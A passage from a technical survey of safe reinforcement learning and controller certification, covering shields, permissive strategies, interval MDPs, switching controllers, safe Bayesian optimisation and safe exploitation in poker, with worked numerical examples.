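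A multi-strategy may also be random, drawing the set of allowed actions by chance at each visit to a state. Dräger and colleagues prove that this can lower the penalty. In the drone example, if forbidding either short route has a penalty of 1, every safe fixed table has a penalty of at least 1. A random multi-strategy can instead allow the short route on each leg with probability q and only the long route otherwise. The most dangerous strategy takes the short route whenever it is allowed, so q must satisfy 2q − 0.1q² ≤ 1. The largest probability that satisfies this is q = 10 − √90, or about 0.513, which lowers the penalty to about 0.974.

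If penalties are static, a best random multi-strategy does not always exist. Suppose that a machine must eventually leave a state in which it can also wait. If the multi-strategy forbids waiting with a small probability ε at each visit, the machine eventually leaves, and the penalty is only ε. Any smaller positive ε lowers the penalty further, but with ε = 0 the machine may wait for ever.

Finding a table whose penalty is below a given value is NP-hard for both fixed and random multi-strategies. The proof encodes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. For fixed tables the problem is in NP, because one can check a proposed table quickly. For random ones, Dräger and colleagues show only that polynomial memory is enough. They doubt that this bound can easily be improved, because an improvement would also settle how hard it is to compare a sum of square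 roots with a given number, a long-standing open question. Square roots can arise even when all the probabilities and penalties are rational, as in the √90 above.

In practice they use mixed integer linear programming, which optimises a linear objective over variables some of which must be whole numbers. For a limit on failure in an MDP, the core of such a program has a variable y(s, a), equal to 1 if the table allows action a in state s and to 0 if it does not, and a number f(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. Each unsafe state has f = 1, the starting state must have f ≤ p, each state must allow at least one action, and for each safe state s and action a,

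f(s) ≥ Σ P(t | s, a)·f(t) − (1 − y(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all next states t. If the table forbids a, the right-hand side is at most 0 and the condition has no effect. If the table allows a, f(s) must be at least the average of f after that action. By induction on the number of steps, f(s) is then at least the true failure probability from s under any strategy that keeps to the table. The numbers need not be exact, since an overestimate is still conservative.

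Random multi-strategies do not fit into this program directly, because it would have to multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values of f. Dräger and colleagues therefore allow only probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. They first show that two sets of actions per state are enough and that, with static penalties, one of the two can always contain the other. Their rounding then raises the probability of drawing the smaller set. Every strategy that fits the rounded version also fits the original, so the requirement still holds. Setting M to the sum of all penalties divided by ε, rounded up, is enough to come within ε of any sound multi-strategy's penalty. In the drone example, M = 10 gives q = 0.5 and no advantage over a fixed table, while M = 100 gives q = 0.51 and a penalty of 0.98. For dynamic penalties, they prove that a suitable M exists but give no formula.

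The solver produces a sequence of sound tables, each better than the last, so an engineer can stop it early. For a model of services in a computing cloud, with about 35,000 states, finding the best fixed table took 4.7 seconds, while finding a single strategy took 0.1 seconds. Model size is a poor guide to solving time, however. The same solver took 3.8 seconds for a model with 97,000 states but 209 seconds for one with 22,000, and a second solver did not finish the smaller model within five minutes.

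Trying several tables can also make up for what one leaves out. This suits a robot that learns the cost of an action only by taking it. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, finds one safe table. The robot learns the lowest-cost strategy within it, the solver excludes what the robot has already tried, and the cycle repeats. Every strategy the robot tries is safe. A program also computes the lowest cost that any strategy could achieve, ignoring safety and assuming the lowest possible cost for each untried action. If the best strategy so far matches this bound, it is optimal and the search can stop. For the drone, the bound is a delay of zero, which only the unsafe strategy achieves, so the search has to go through both tables. With 20 legs, it could need a very large number of rounds.

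### What a single run reveals

A shield with memory can avoid choosing between the drone's two tables by allowing the short route on the second leg only if the drone took the long route on the first. This rule accepts exactly the three safe strategies in the first table. Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield with unlimited memory can always do as well.

A shield here is a function that receives the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, which may be random, and returns the choice to carry out. The history includes the probabilities with which the agent chose earlier actions. The shield *allows* a strategy if it never changes the strategy's choices. Ideally, the resulting strategy would be safe whatever the agent proposes, and the shield would allow every safe strategy. The classical shield achieves both when the limit on the probability of failure is zero.

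For any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of failure, there are systems in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe strategy. The proof needs only five states. Suppose that chance sends the system to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, that each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and that the limit is 0.5. A safe strategy may use the fatal action in one room but not in both. Now suppose an agent proposes the fatal action in room 1. This is acceptable if the agent would have acted harmlessly in room 2, but the run never reaches room 2, so the shield cannot check. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that uses it in both fails with certainty. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with the safe strategy that uses the action only in that room.

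A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs that did not happen. The *optimistic* shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible in all of them. Let V(s) be the least achievable failure probability from state s. At each step, the shield computes how much the agent's choice raises this least probability and multiplies the increase by the probability of reaching that point. It blocks any choice that would bring the total of these products above p − V(start). This shield allows every safe strategy, but it guarantees only that the agent's choices so far are compatible with some safe strategy.

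In the drone example, the shield works perfectly for agents that do not randomise. But an agent could toss a coin to choose the first route and always take the short route on the second leg. The first leg then adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the sum. The second leg adds 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 if the drone took the short route first and survived, or 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if it took the long route first. The sum is therefore 0.095 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Neither exceeds 0.1, so the shield allows every choice, but the drone crashes with probability 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.05 = 0.145.

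The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would take the riskiest possible actions wherever its choices have not been observed. It permits a risk only once the observed choices have brought the worst-case probability of failure down to the limit, and it is always safe. In the drone example, it forbids the short route on the first leg but allows it on the second. In the two-room example, it forbids both fatal actions.

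*Saturated* shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further strategy. In the two-room example, a shield may permit the fatal action with probability up to r in room 1 and up to 1 − r in room 2. Each r between 0 and 1 gives a different saturated shield. (The paper's formula caps the harmless action in the second room, which must be a slip.) Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but the proof for MDPs with cycles relies on the axiom of choice and yields no algorithm.

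They can compute a safe shield that moves towards a saturated one. They start by allowing only the least risky actions, then go through a log of past runs. For each recorded history and choice, they calculate the highest failure probability of any strategy the shield would allow with that choice added. If this is within the limit, they add the choice. The order of the log matters because a useless risk that comes early can leave too little of the allowed failure probability for a useful one later.

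An online version builds the log while the agent operates, but it updates the shield only between runs, because updating during a run would be unsafe. In the two-room example, the updated shield would permit the fatal action in whichever room the run reached, so every run could end in failure.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem, with up to 87,000 states. They compared greedy, timid and random agents. The selected results below show the share of the agent's choices that each shield allows and, in brackets, the resulting failure probability. The δ-shield is an earlier heuristic that blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable failure probability by more than a set amount.

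| Task and agent | Limit | Failure with no shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield | Built from a log | Built from a log, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% (0) | 2% (0) | 20% (0.100) | 2% (0) |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.2 | 0.125 | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) | 74% (0.125) |
| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 85% (0.050) | 84% (0.044) |
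| Smaller drone grid, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 66% (0.200) | 24% (0.054) |
| Smaller drone grid, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72% (0) | 84% (0.052) | 72% (0) | 81% (0.027) |

The δ-shield evaluates each action separately, so in the drone example it allows both short routes or neither. In the experiments it often behaved either like the zero-risk shield or like no shield at all. The log-built shields stayed within the limit and usually allowed more than any other safe shield, but not in the last row, where the agent acts at random. Such an agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, so permissions tied to whole histories rarely apply, whereas a shield without memory applies a permission whenever the same state recurs.

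A zero-risk strategy existed in all these tasks, so the experiments measure how much the zero-risk requirement restricts the agent. They do not test the shields on systems where zero risk is impossible. The results also show that an agent can use all the risk the limit allows. With the log-built shield, the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid failed with probability 0.010, 0.050 and 0.200 when the limit was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 respectively. Whoever sets the limit should expect failures at that rate, since an optimiser will use any permitted risk that saves effort.

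### Declaring the risk in advance

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, describes a shield that is sound and, under certain conditions, allows the agent to do as well as the best safe strategy. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the agent has to give the shield more information. At each step, the agent proposes an action and, for every possible next state, a *violation budget*, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur from that state onwards.

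The run starts with a budget of p. In a state with budget y, the shield accepts a proposal if the expected next budget is at most y and each next state's budget is at least β, an upper bound on the failure probability that a careful strategy can achieve from that state. An unsafe state has β = 1, so its budget must be 1.

In the two rooms, the agent begins with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before chance picks the room. It can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. To take a fatal action in both rooms, it would need an average budget of 1, so the shield rejects that proposal. Information about the other room is now available because the agent had to commit to a budget for each room before chance picked one.

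For the drone, taking the short route first uses up the whole budget of 0.1, since a crash has budget 1 and probability 0.1. If the drone survives, it has to take the long route. An agent that tosses a coin can divide the budget differently. It can keep 0.1 for the second leg after surviving the short route, and 0.01 after the long one, because

0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1.

After the short route, the drone may take the short route again, and after the long route it may take the short route with probability 0.1. The drone takes both risks in 45 per cent of runs, yet the overall crash probability is exactly 0.1. No table of allowed actions for the two legs could permit this strategy without also permitting an unsafe one.

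The method is sound because the expected budget never increases. It starts at p, and any run that has failed has a budget of 1, so the probability of failure cannot exceed p. Learning is harder, however, because the learner must choose budgets as well as actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets in their implementation.

### From cells to an uncertain MDP

If the states are continuous, one can still write down the least failure probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the recursion for H steps. With no steps left, V is 1 outside φ and 0 inside. With more steps left, V is still 1 outside φ, and for a state x inside φ

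V_k(x) = min over actions a of the expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state.

Under mild conditions, a deterministic strategy that depends only on the state and the step number achieves this minimum. But computing it would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each of uncountably many states. Stochastic barrier functions bound the recursion without dividing the state space into cells. The alternative is to replace the system by an *uncertain MDP* on finitely many cells.

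For each cell C, action a and cell D, a program computes the lowest and the highest probability of landing in D as x varies over C. The resulting interval replaces the arrow that earlier grids drew from C to D. The recursion then becomes

U_k(C) = min over actions a of the largest possible value of Σ μ(D)·U_{k+1}(D),

where μ ranges over all ways of assigning a probability to each cell that respect the intervals and add up to 1. For cells that are not wholly inside φ, U is always 1.

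The recursion gives an upper bound on the failure probability, by induction on the number of remaining steps. Suppose that, for every cell D, U_{k+1}(D) is at least the failure probability from every state in D when the controller follows the actions that the recursion selected. For any x in C, the true probabilities of landing in each cell lie within the intervals, so they are among the candidates for μ. The true failure probability from x is therefore at most the maximum over μ. As with arrows, the proof still holds if the intervals are too wide, but it fails if an interval misses a true probability.

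In the one-dimensional system with a normal disturbance of standard deviation 0.1, a push to the left from a state x in the cell [0.75, 1) gives a next state whose mean, 1.5x − 0.5, lies between 0.625 and 1. The following table shows the resulting intervals, and its last column gives the failure bound with one step left.

| Next state | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Failure bound from there |
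|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.789 | 0.000 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.106 | 0.789 | 0.500 |
| above 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

To find the largest average, start every row at its lowest probability and give the remainder to the worst rows first. The region above 1 takes 0.5, its maximum. The cell from 0.75 to 1 then takes as much as is left, which brings it to 0.494, while the other two rows stay at 0.006 and 0. With two steps left, the failure bound for the cell is therefore

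0.5 × 1 + 0.494 × 0.5 = 0.747.

The other two actions are worse. The exact failure probability at the edge of the cell, as x approaches 1, is about 0.594. The bound is higher because the recursion treats every state that lands between 0.75 and 1 as if it were at the dangerous end of the cell. This is the probabilistic version of the jumps that the square grid allowed the circling point. For x = 0.8, the probability of leaving the range on the next step is about 0.1 per cent, but the cell's one-step bound is 50 per cent. As the cells shrink, the intervals narrow and the bound approaches the true value.

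### Intervals from data

The intervals can also represent uncertainty about the transition probabilities of a system that is already finite. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action in each state many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition probability. If there are ψ possible transitions and each interval is wrong with probability at most τ, all the intervals are right with probability at least 1 − ψτ. They then compute β with the same worst-case recursion and use it to build the budget shield. With at least that probability, every strategy the shield accepts stays within the limit on the real system, during and after learning.

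Transitions that never occur in the data make it hard to limit the probability of failure. With 500 possible transitions and 95 per cent confidence overall, 1,000 samples without a move to the pit still leave an upper bound of about 1 per cent. If this happens in every state, the worst-case failure probability over 100 steps can reach 63 per cent, and no shield meets a reasonable limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two remedies that rely on the engineer's knowledge. In the first, the engineer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. In the second, the engineer knows a minimum probability for any real transition. Once the lower bounds for the observed transitions from a state add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another transition.

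The experiments cover two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the method sometimes could not build a shield, and when it could, the agents earned less reward. With more samples, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with an alternative shield, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, often earned more reward with few samples but frequently broke the limit on the probability of failure. The safety rates were measured over 15 evaluation runs for each of three random seeds. These runs are enough to show the alternative shield's larger violations but too few to confirm a small failure probability, so the main evidence that the robust shield is safe is the proof.

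The proof of optimality applies in fewer cases than the proof of soundness. If the shield receives only a simplified state, the optimality proof holds only when the sequence of simplified states and actions determines the sequence of real ones. Otherwise the best safe strategy may behave differently in two situations that the shield cannot distinguish, in which case the shield cannot certify it.

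### The cheapest strategy within the limit

The goal is to minimise expected cost while keeping the probability of staying safe throughout the run at or above 1 − p. Control theorists call this safety requirement a *joint chance constraint* because it covers all the steps together. An easy way to satisfy it is to limit the failure probability of each of the H steps to p/H, since the probability that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of these, which is at most p. But this limit can be much stricter than necessary. For the drone it allows at most 0.05 per leg, which rules out both short routes for a deterministic strategy. The mean delay is then 20 minutes, although 9 is possible.

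A more accurate method minimises expected cost plus a penalty λ times the failure probability. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP problem. For the drone, the strategy that minimises this sum takes both short routes if λ is below 100 minutes, the short route and then the long one if λ is between 100 and 110 minutes, and both long routes if λ is above 110 minutes. A penalty alone gave no guarantee for the bouncing ball, but here the program also calculates the failure probability of each strategy it finds and raises λ until that probability is within the limit.

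The best strategy may be randomised, even though minimising the failure probability alone never requires randomisation. With a limit of 0.15, the best fixed strategy for the drone still has a mean delay of 9 minutes, and its crash probability is below the limit. At λ = 100, taking the short route twice and taking it only on the first leg are equally good. If the drone chooses between these two strategies at random before take-off, taking the short route twice with probability 5/9, the crash probability is exactly 0.15 and the mean delay falls to 4 minutes.

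On a grid, the program can estimate costs at the centre of each cell, since an error there only makes the chosen strategy more expensive than expected. But it must compute an upper bound on the failure probability, using the worst-case recursion with the strategy's own actions, and compare this bound with p. Choosing between two strategies at random before the start preserves the guarantee, because the mixture's failure probability is at most the average of the two bounds, weighted by the probability of choosing each strategy.

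Alternatively, the program can include the budget in the state and search for the best action for each combination of state and budget. The budget is continuous, so it needs its own grid, and rounding it down is conservative. Every rounded budget stays feasible if the program rounds down to the state's value of β plus a multiple of some small g. The expected budget still never increases, so the limit holds for any g. Rounding loses less than g per step, so with p = 0.1, 100 steps, g = 0.0001 and exact transition probabilities, every strategy whose failure probability is at most 0.09 remains available.

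## The case for restricting the strategies instead of dividing the states

Every method so far works out which actions are safe in each state or cell. A common model of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has 14 variables. That is far too many for a grid, as with the robot arm's joints.

Some researchers therefore leave the states undivided and restrict the optimiser to a simple family of strategies. They prove that every member of the family is safe, then let the optimiser search it freely. Ben-Tal and colleagues take the same approach to single decisions, such as how to load a lorry, with safe convex approximations. The best safe strategy may lie outside the family. If the optimiser can switch between members during a run, the proof has to cover every order of switching as well as every member.

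### A menu of controllers

Suppose an engineer has a short menu of controllers, and a learner picks one of them at each step. Even two controllers give infinitely many strategies. If there is a set X of safe states such that every controller on the menu keeps the system in X at the next step, whatever the disturbance, then a run that starts in X stays there under any sequence of choices. The learner can therefore explore at random from the first step without a shield.

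Switching between controllers can be unsafe even when each controller is safe on its own. Take a system with two variables, where controller 1 moves the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and controller 2 moves it to (0, 2x). Either controller, used twice in a row, brings any state to (0, 0). But alternating between them takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then to (0, 4), then to (8, 0), and the state keeps growing without limit. Controller 1 keeps states inside the rectangle with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1/2, and controller 2 keeps them inside the one with |x| ≤ 1/2 and |y| ≤ 1. However, each controller can move states out of the other's rectangle. Controller 1 can also move states out of the overlap, since it takes (0, 1/2) to (1, 0).

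Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, use a menu of controllers for a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover there. They describe the flight by a list z of 14 errors: those in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) along three axes, plus those in the heading and its rate of change. Each controller multiplies the errors by fixed numbers, called gains, which set how strongly it corrects them. The menu is a finite table of gain vectors k, and a neural network learns when to use each one.

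For each k, the paper proves that there is a matrix P(k) for which V(z) = zᵀP(k)z falls whenever the error z is large, so z never leaves a certain ellipsoid V(z) ≤ ρ. The paper then concludes that all the controllers keep one common set invariant, which does not follow because P(k) and its ellipsoid change with k, just as the rectangles differed in the example. The paper also defines the safe set as a ball, ‖z‖ < δ, but under a stable controller z can leave a ball before it returns. For instance, controller 1 moves (0, 1) to (2, 0) on the way to (0, 0).

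A single matrix P that works for every k would close this gap. P must make A(k)ᵀP + PA(k) negative definite for every k on the menu, where A(k) is the matrix that gives the rate of change of the errors. Convex optimisation can search for such a P. Since A(k) is linear in the gains apart from a constant term, a P that works at the corners of a box of gains works for every gain vector inside it. But if the gains differ widely, such a P may not exist.

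Another remedy is to make the learner keep each choice until the errors have shrunk enough for a switch to be harmless. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum holding time, but only to avoid excessive switching, and their proof does not use it. In their tests, a strategy that chose at random switched an average of 987 times in 1,000 time steps, so the holding time there was evidently one step.

| Strategy | Mean reward | Mean number of switches | Largest pitch angle |
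|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| Learned, with 10% random choices | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| Learned, with 30% random choices | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| Random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

Each strategy completed 40 flights without leaving the safety limits. The learned strategy performed best, which supports the claim that learning can improve performance within the menu. The flights are weak evidence of safety, because 40 clean flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Random switching is also a weak test. In the two-variable example, it soon picks the same controller twice in a row, which brings the state to (0, 0), so it would almost never reveal the danger of alternating between controllers.

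### A box around a neural network

A neural network that chooses actions is a strategy with many adjustable parameters. If a network has learned to act safely in one task, training it for another can make it forget. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prevent this by restricting the parameters to a box in which every network is safe on the first task. The method has three steps:

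1. List every state in which some action could lead to an unsafe state at the next step, and note which actions are safe there.
2. Start from a network that chooses safely in all of these states. Find an interval around each of its parameters such that every network within the intervals also chooses safely, and make the product of the widths as large as possible.
3. Train the network on the new task. After each update, move any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearer end.

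For example, suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and acts safely when ab ≥ 1. Training on the first task gave a = b = 2. The largest safe box centred there lets both parameters range from 1 to 3, since the smallest product is then 1. If training on the new task gives a = 4 and b = 0.5, the last step changes these to a = 3 and b = 1. The network with a = 4 and b = 0.5 was also safe, because its product is 2, but any box centred on (2, 2) that contains it also contains unsafe networks.

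For a real network, the program bounds the possible outputs layer by layer, using interval arithmetic. Each layer adds unnecessary width to the intervals, as each step did to the boxes around the circling point, so deeper networks get smaller certified boxes.

The network gives each action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. The program uses the total probability of the safe actions as a smooth quantity to optimise. If m actions are safe, a total above m/(m + 1) guarantees that the agent takes a safe action, because at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With a lower total, the agent may or may not act safely. For example, with two safe actions and one unsafe one, the agent acts safely if the safe probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15. If they are 0.38 and 0.23, their total is higher, but the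 unsafe action has probability 0.39 and the agent takes it.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross ice without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the second task. The table shows what the agents did on the original 4 × 4 lake after training on the second task. Elastic weight consolidation is an established method that penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the first task.

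| Training on the second task | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Safe episodes | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.3 |
| Restricted to the box | 100% | 100% | 0.9 |

All three agents always reached the goal on the second lake, so the box did not reduce performance there. On the largest lakes tested, which were 8 × 8 squares, the restricted agent did slightly worse on the second task. In the other world, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the box again preserved safe behaviour on the first task. The certificate does not protect skill, however, and the reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training.

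It also does not cover the new task, so the agent may fall into the new holes while it learns. Even on the first task, it applies only if the agent always takes the most probable action. It therefore does not cover exploration, because the training algorithm draws actions at random.

Looking one step ahead is enough only if every safe state has a safe action. In the five-square game, if the left move fails in square 3, no action there is safe and the method cannot start. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the list of safe actions from a shield instead, which would solve this problem. Their method also needs a finite list of all the dangerous states, so it still faces the difficulty of dividing a continuous space with many variables.

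### Testing a grid of settings

A strategy often has only a few settings, such as a speed limit or a confidence threshold. Without a usable model of the system, an engineer can try a finite number of settings and certify those that pass a statistical test. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents this approach, called Learn then Test, and its later extensions.

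Let λ₁, …, λ_K be the candidate settings, and let R(λ) be the average loss under λ, such as the probability that a run fails. A setting is reliable if R(λ) ≤ α. For each setting, the program computes a *p-value*, an upper bound on the probability that a setting with R(λ) > α would do at least as well as this one did. It certifies the setting if the p-value is at most δ/K. Dividing by K, as when testing twenty shields, keeps the probability of certifying at least one unreliable setting at or below δ.

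Suppose there are 20 settings, the acceptable failure rate is 5 per cent and δ is 1 per cent. A setting with no failures in n runs has a p-value of 0.95ⁿ, so after correcting for testing 20 settings, it needs 149 clean runs to be certified. Without the correction, 90 would seem enough. With it, the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, so an optimiser may choose whichever performs best on its objective, even if it uses the same data.

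Farzaneh and Simeone also describe tests that limit only the expected fraction of unreliable settings among those certified. These tests certify more settings, but an optimiser may well select an unreliable one.

If the engineer can rank the settings in advance from most to least cautious, they can reduce the number of runs by testing the settings in that order at the full level δ and stopping at the first one that does not pass. An unreliable setting is certified only if the first unreliable one in the order passes, which has probability at most δ. Each setting then needs only 90 clean runs to pass.

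Newer versions of the test let the engineer abandon poor settings after a few failures and continue with the others for as long as necessary. They treat the test as a series of bets against the assumption that a setting is unreliable. In the example with 20 settings, a bettor could start with one unit of money for each setting and stake half the current balance on every run. A success multiplies the balance by 0.5 + 0.5/0.95, or about 1.026, and a failure multiplies it by 0.5. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent or more, the expected balance never increases, so the probability that it ever reaches 2,000 units is at most 1 in 2,000. The program can therefore check the balance after every run and certify the setting as soon as it reaches 2,000. This takes 293 clean runs, and each failure adds about 27. The fixed test needs fewer clean runs, but the engineer has to choose their number in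 advance.

All these tests assume that the test runs follow the same distribution as later use. They can also reject an unreliable setting only by trying it, so they suit a simulator better than an expensive machine.

### Extending a tested set

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, tries to avoid unsafe settings even during the search. It is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Let h(a) be an unknown measure of safety for setting a, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required distance, so that a is safe if h(a) ≥ 0. The engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe. The program then repeats three steps:

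1. It computes an estimate μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a) for every setting.
2. It certifies the settings where the lower bound μ(a) − βσ(a) is at least 0.
3. It tries a certified setting that may have the best performance or may help to certify others.

The guarantee depends on β, which determines the width of the bounds. Choosing β in SafeOpt requires a number B that limits how much h can vary. The model uses a *kernel* k(a, a′) to measure the similarity of two settings, for example exp(−(a − a′)²/2), which is a bump centred at a′. The functions built from such bumps form a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, where functions that vary more sharply have a larger norm. If the norm of h is at most B and there is no measurement noise, h(a) differs from μ(a) by at most B·σ(a). With noise, β also depends on the data.

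Suppose one noiseless experiment at a₀ gives h(a₀) = 1. With the kernel above, μ(a) = k(a, a₀) and σ(a) = √(1 − k(a, a₀)²). The program certifies every setting within 0.47 of a₀ if B = 2, but only those within 0.25 if B = 4. If the candidate settings are 0.3 apart, the program certifies nothing new with B = 4, and the search cannot proceed. But if the true norm is 4 and the engineer chose B = 2, the program certifies the next candidate even though h may be negative there.

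*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) criticises these algorithms because the norm bound B is hard to choose. An engineer cannot tune B by trial and error, since safety has to hold from the first experiment, and with a very cautious value the search can get stuck. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that many implementations choose β by rule of thumb and so lose the guarantee. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they depend on a numerical bound on the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions reported safety violations caused by wrongly chosen model parameters.

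Several successors estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. These estimates need their own assumptions, because no finite number of measurements rules out a narrow dip between the settings tried. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the bounds to various kinds of noise and criticises most earlier algorithms for setting β by hand. Other recent work, such as *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), still requires a known bound on the norm.

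These critics propose LoSBO, which uses a Lipschitz constant L instead. A measured value of 1 then certifies every setting within a distance of 1/L from the measured one, minus an allowance for noise. Engineers can interpret L more easily than B, and researchers have used a method of this kind to tune the steering controllers of cars. Engineers still have to know L, though, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* notes that finding an upper bound for it is not trivial.

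*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends such assumptions because no strategy can be certified without some structural knowledge of the system. That is correct, but it does not justify a particular value of B. The critics accept that some assumption is necessary and want one that an engineer can check against what is known about the machine.

### Guarantees against an opponent

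In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. This subsection follows game theorists in calling a strategy safe if it guarantees at least a given expected payoff against every opponent. The following table gives the payoffs to a player who chooses Up or Down while the opponent chooses Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | −1 |
| **Down** | −1 | 1 |

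If the player chooses Up with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p − 1 against Left and 1 − 2p against Right. The two are equal at p = 1/3, which guarantees 1/3. No other p guarantees as much, so 1/3 is the *value* of the game, v. A player who is willing to guarantee only v − ε can use any p that satisfies

4p − 1 ≥ 1/3 − ε and 1 − 2p ≥ 1/3 − ε.

For ε = 1/3, these two inequalities allow every p from 1/4 to 1/2. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines SAFE(ε) as the set of strategies that guarantee at least v − ε. Finitely many linear inequalities describe this infinite set exactly, one for each deterministic strategy of the opponent. Randomised strategies require no further inequalities, because the payoff against them is an average of payoffs that the inequalities already cover.

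The set is useful if the opponent plays badly. Suppose the opponent chooses Left half the time. The expected payoff is p, so always choosing Up would earn 1. But an opponent who noticed could switch to Right and reduce the payoff to −1. Within SAFE(1/3), the best choice is p = 1/2, which earns 1/2 instead of the game's value of 1/3, and the expected payoff cannot fall below 0.

### Why abstraction weakens the guarantee in poker

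Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. Programs therefore solve a smaller game that groups similar hands and permits only a few bet sizes, then translate the solution back to the full game.

Such an abstraction is not conservative, because the smaller game also limits what the opponent can do and see. A grid model that omitted some arrows would have the same flaw. Suppose the opponent in the small example has a third move, which pays the player −2 against Up and 1 against Down. A player who solved the game without this move would choose p = 1/3 and expect to guarantee 1/3, but the opponent could use the third move to reduce the payoff to 0. In the full game, the most the player can guarantee is 1/7, by choosing p = 2/7.

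Jeary and Turrini measured this effect in variants of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. With four bet sizes, a nearly perfect strategy for the first player has a worst-case average of −£0.056 per hand. Strategies from abstractions with three, two and one bet sizes have worst cases of −£0.118, −£0.179 and −£0.297. Grouping cards lowers the worst case less. In a game with six cards, it falls from −£0.061 to −£0.098 when the abstraction has only three.

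They respond by lowering the guarantee. Let v′ be the worst-case payoff of the strategy the player already has. An algorithm is *prime-safe* if its expected total payoff over T hands is at least T·v′. The program tracks how much the opponent's mistakes have been worth so far compared with v′, assuming the strongest opponent consistent with the moves it has seen. It may then risk up to that amount to exploit the opponent.

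In the game with the third move, v′ = 0 at p = 1/3. If the opponent plays Left or Right in the first hand, the program's expected payoff is 1/3, so it can risk an expected loss of 1/3 in the next hand, which permits any p between 1/6 and 4/9. Even if the opponent then replies optimally, the expected total over both hands is at least 0.

In the bet-size experiments, the boldest of the three algorithms raised the average payoff of the one-bet strategy from £0.43 to £0.66 per hand against a random opponent. Against an opponent who played randomly for 100 hands and then countered perfectly for 900, it reduced the average loss from £0.22 to £0.15 per hand. But prime-safety offers little protection to a player who starts with a poor strategy, because v′ is then low. Calculating v′ also requires finding the opponent's best reply in the full game, which is infeasible to do exactly for no-limit hold'em.

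### Checking the strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, directly check each new strategy against a budget ε, which the player sets as the largest acceptable expected loss per hand relative to the value of the game. The program looks for habits in the opponent's play that differ from perfect play by more than chance could explain, and uses them to build a cautious model of the opponent. It then computes a reply to an opponent who follows this model with weight w and otherwise plays freely. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, explains that an earlier version of this technique, the *restricted Nash response*, gives the best reply to the model within SAFE(ε) for some ε.

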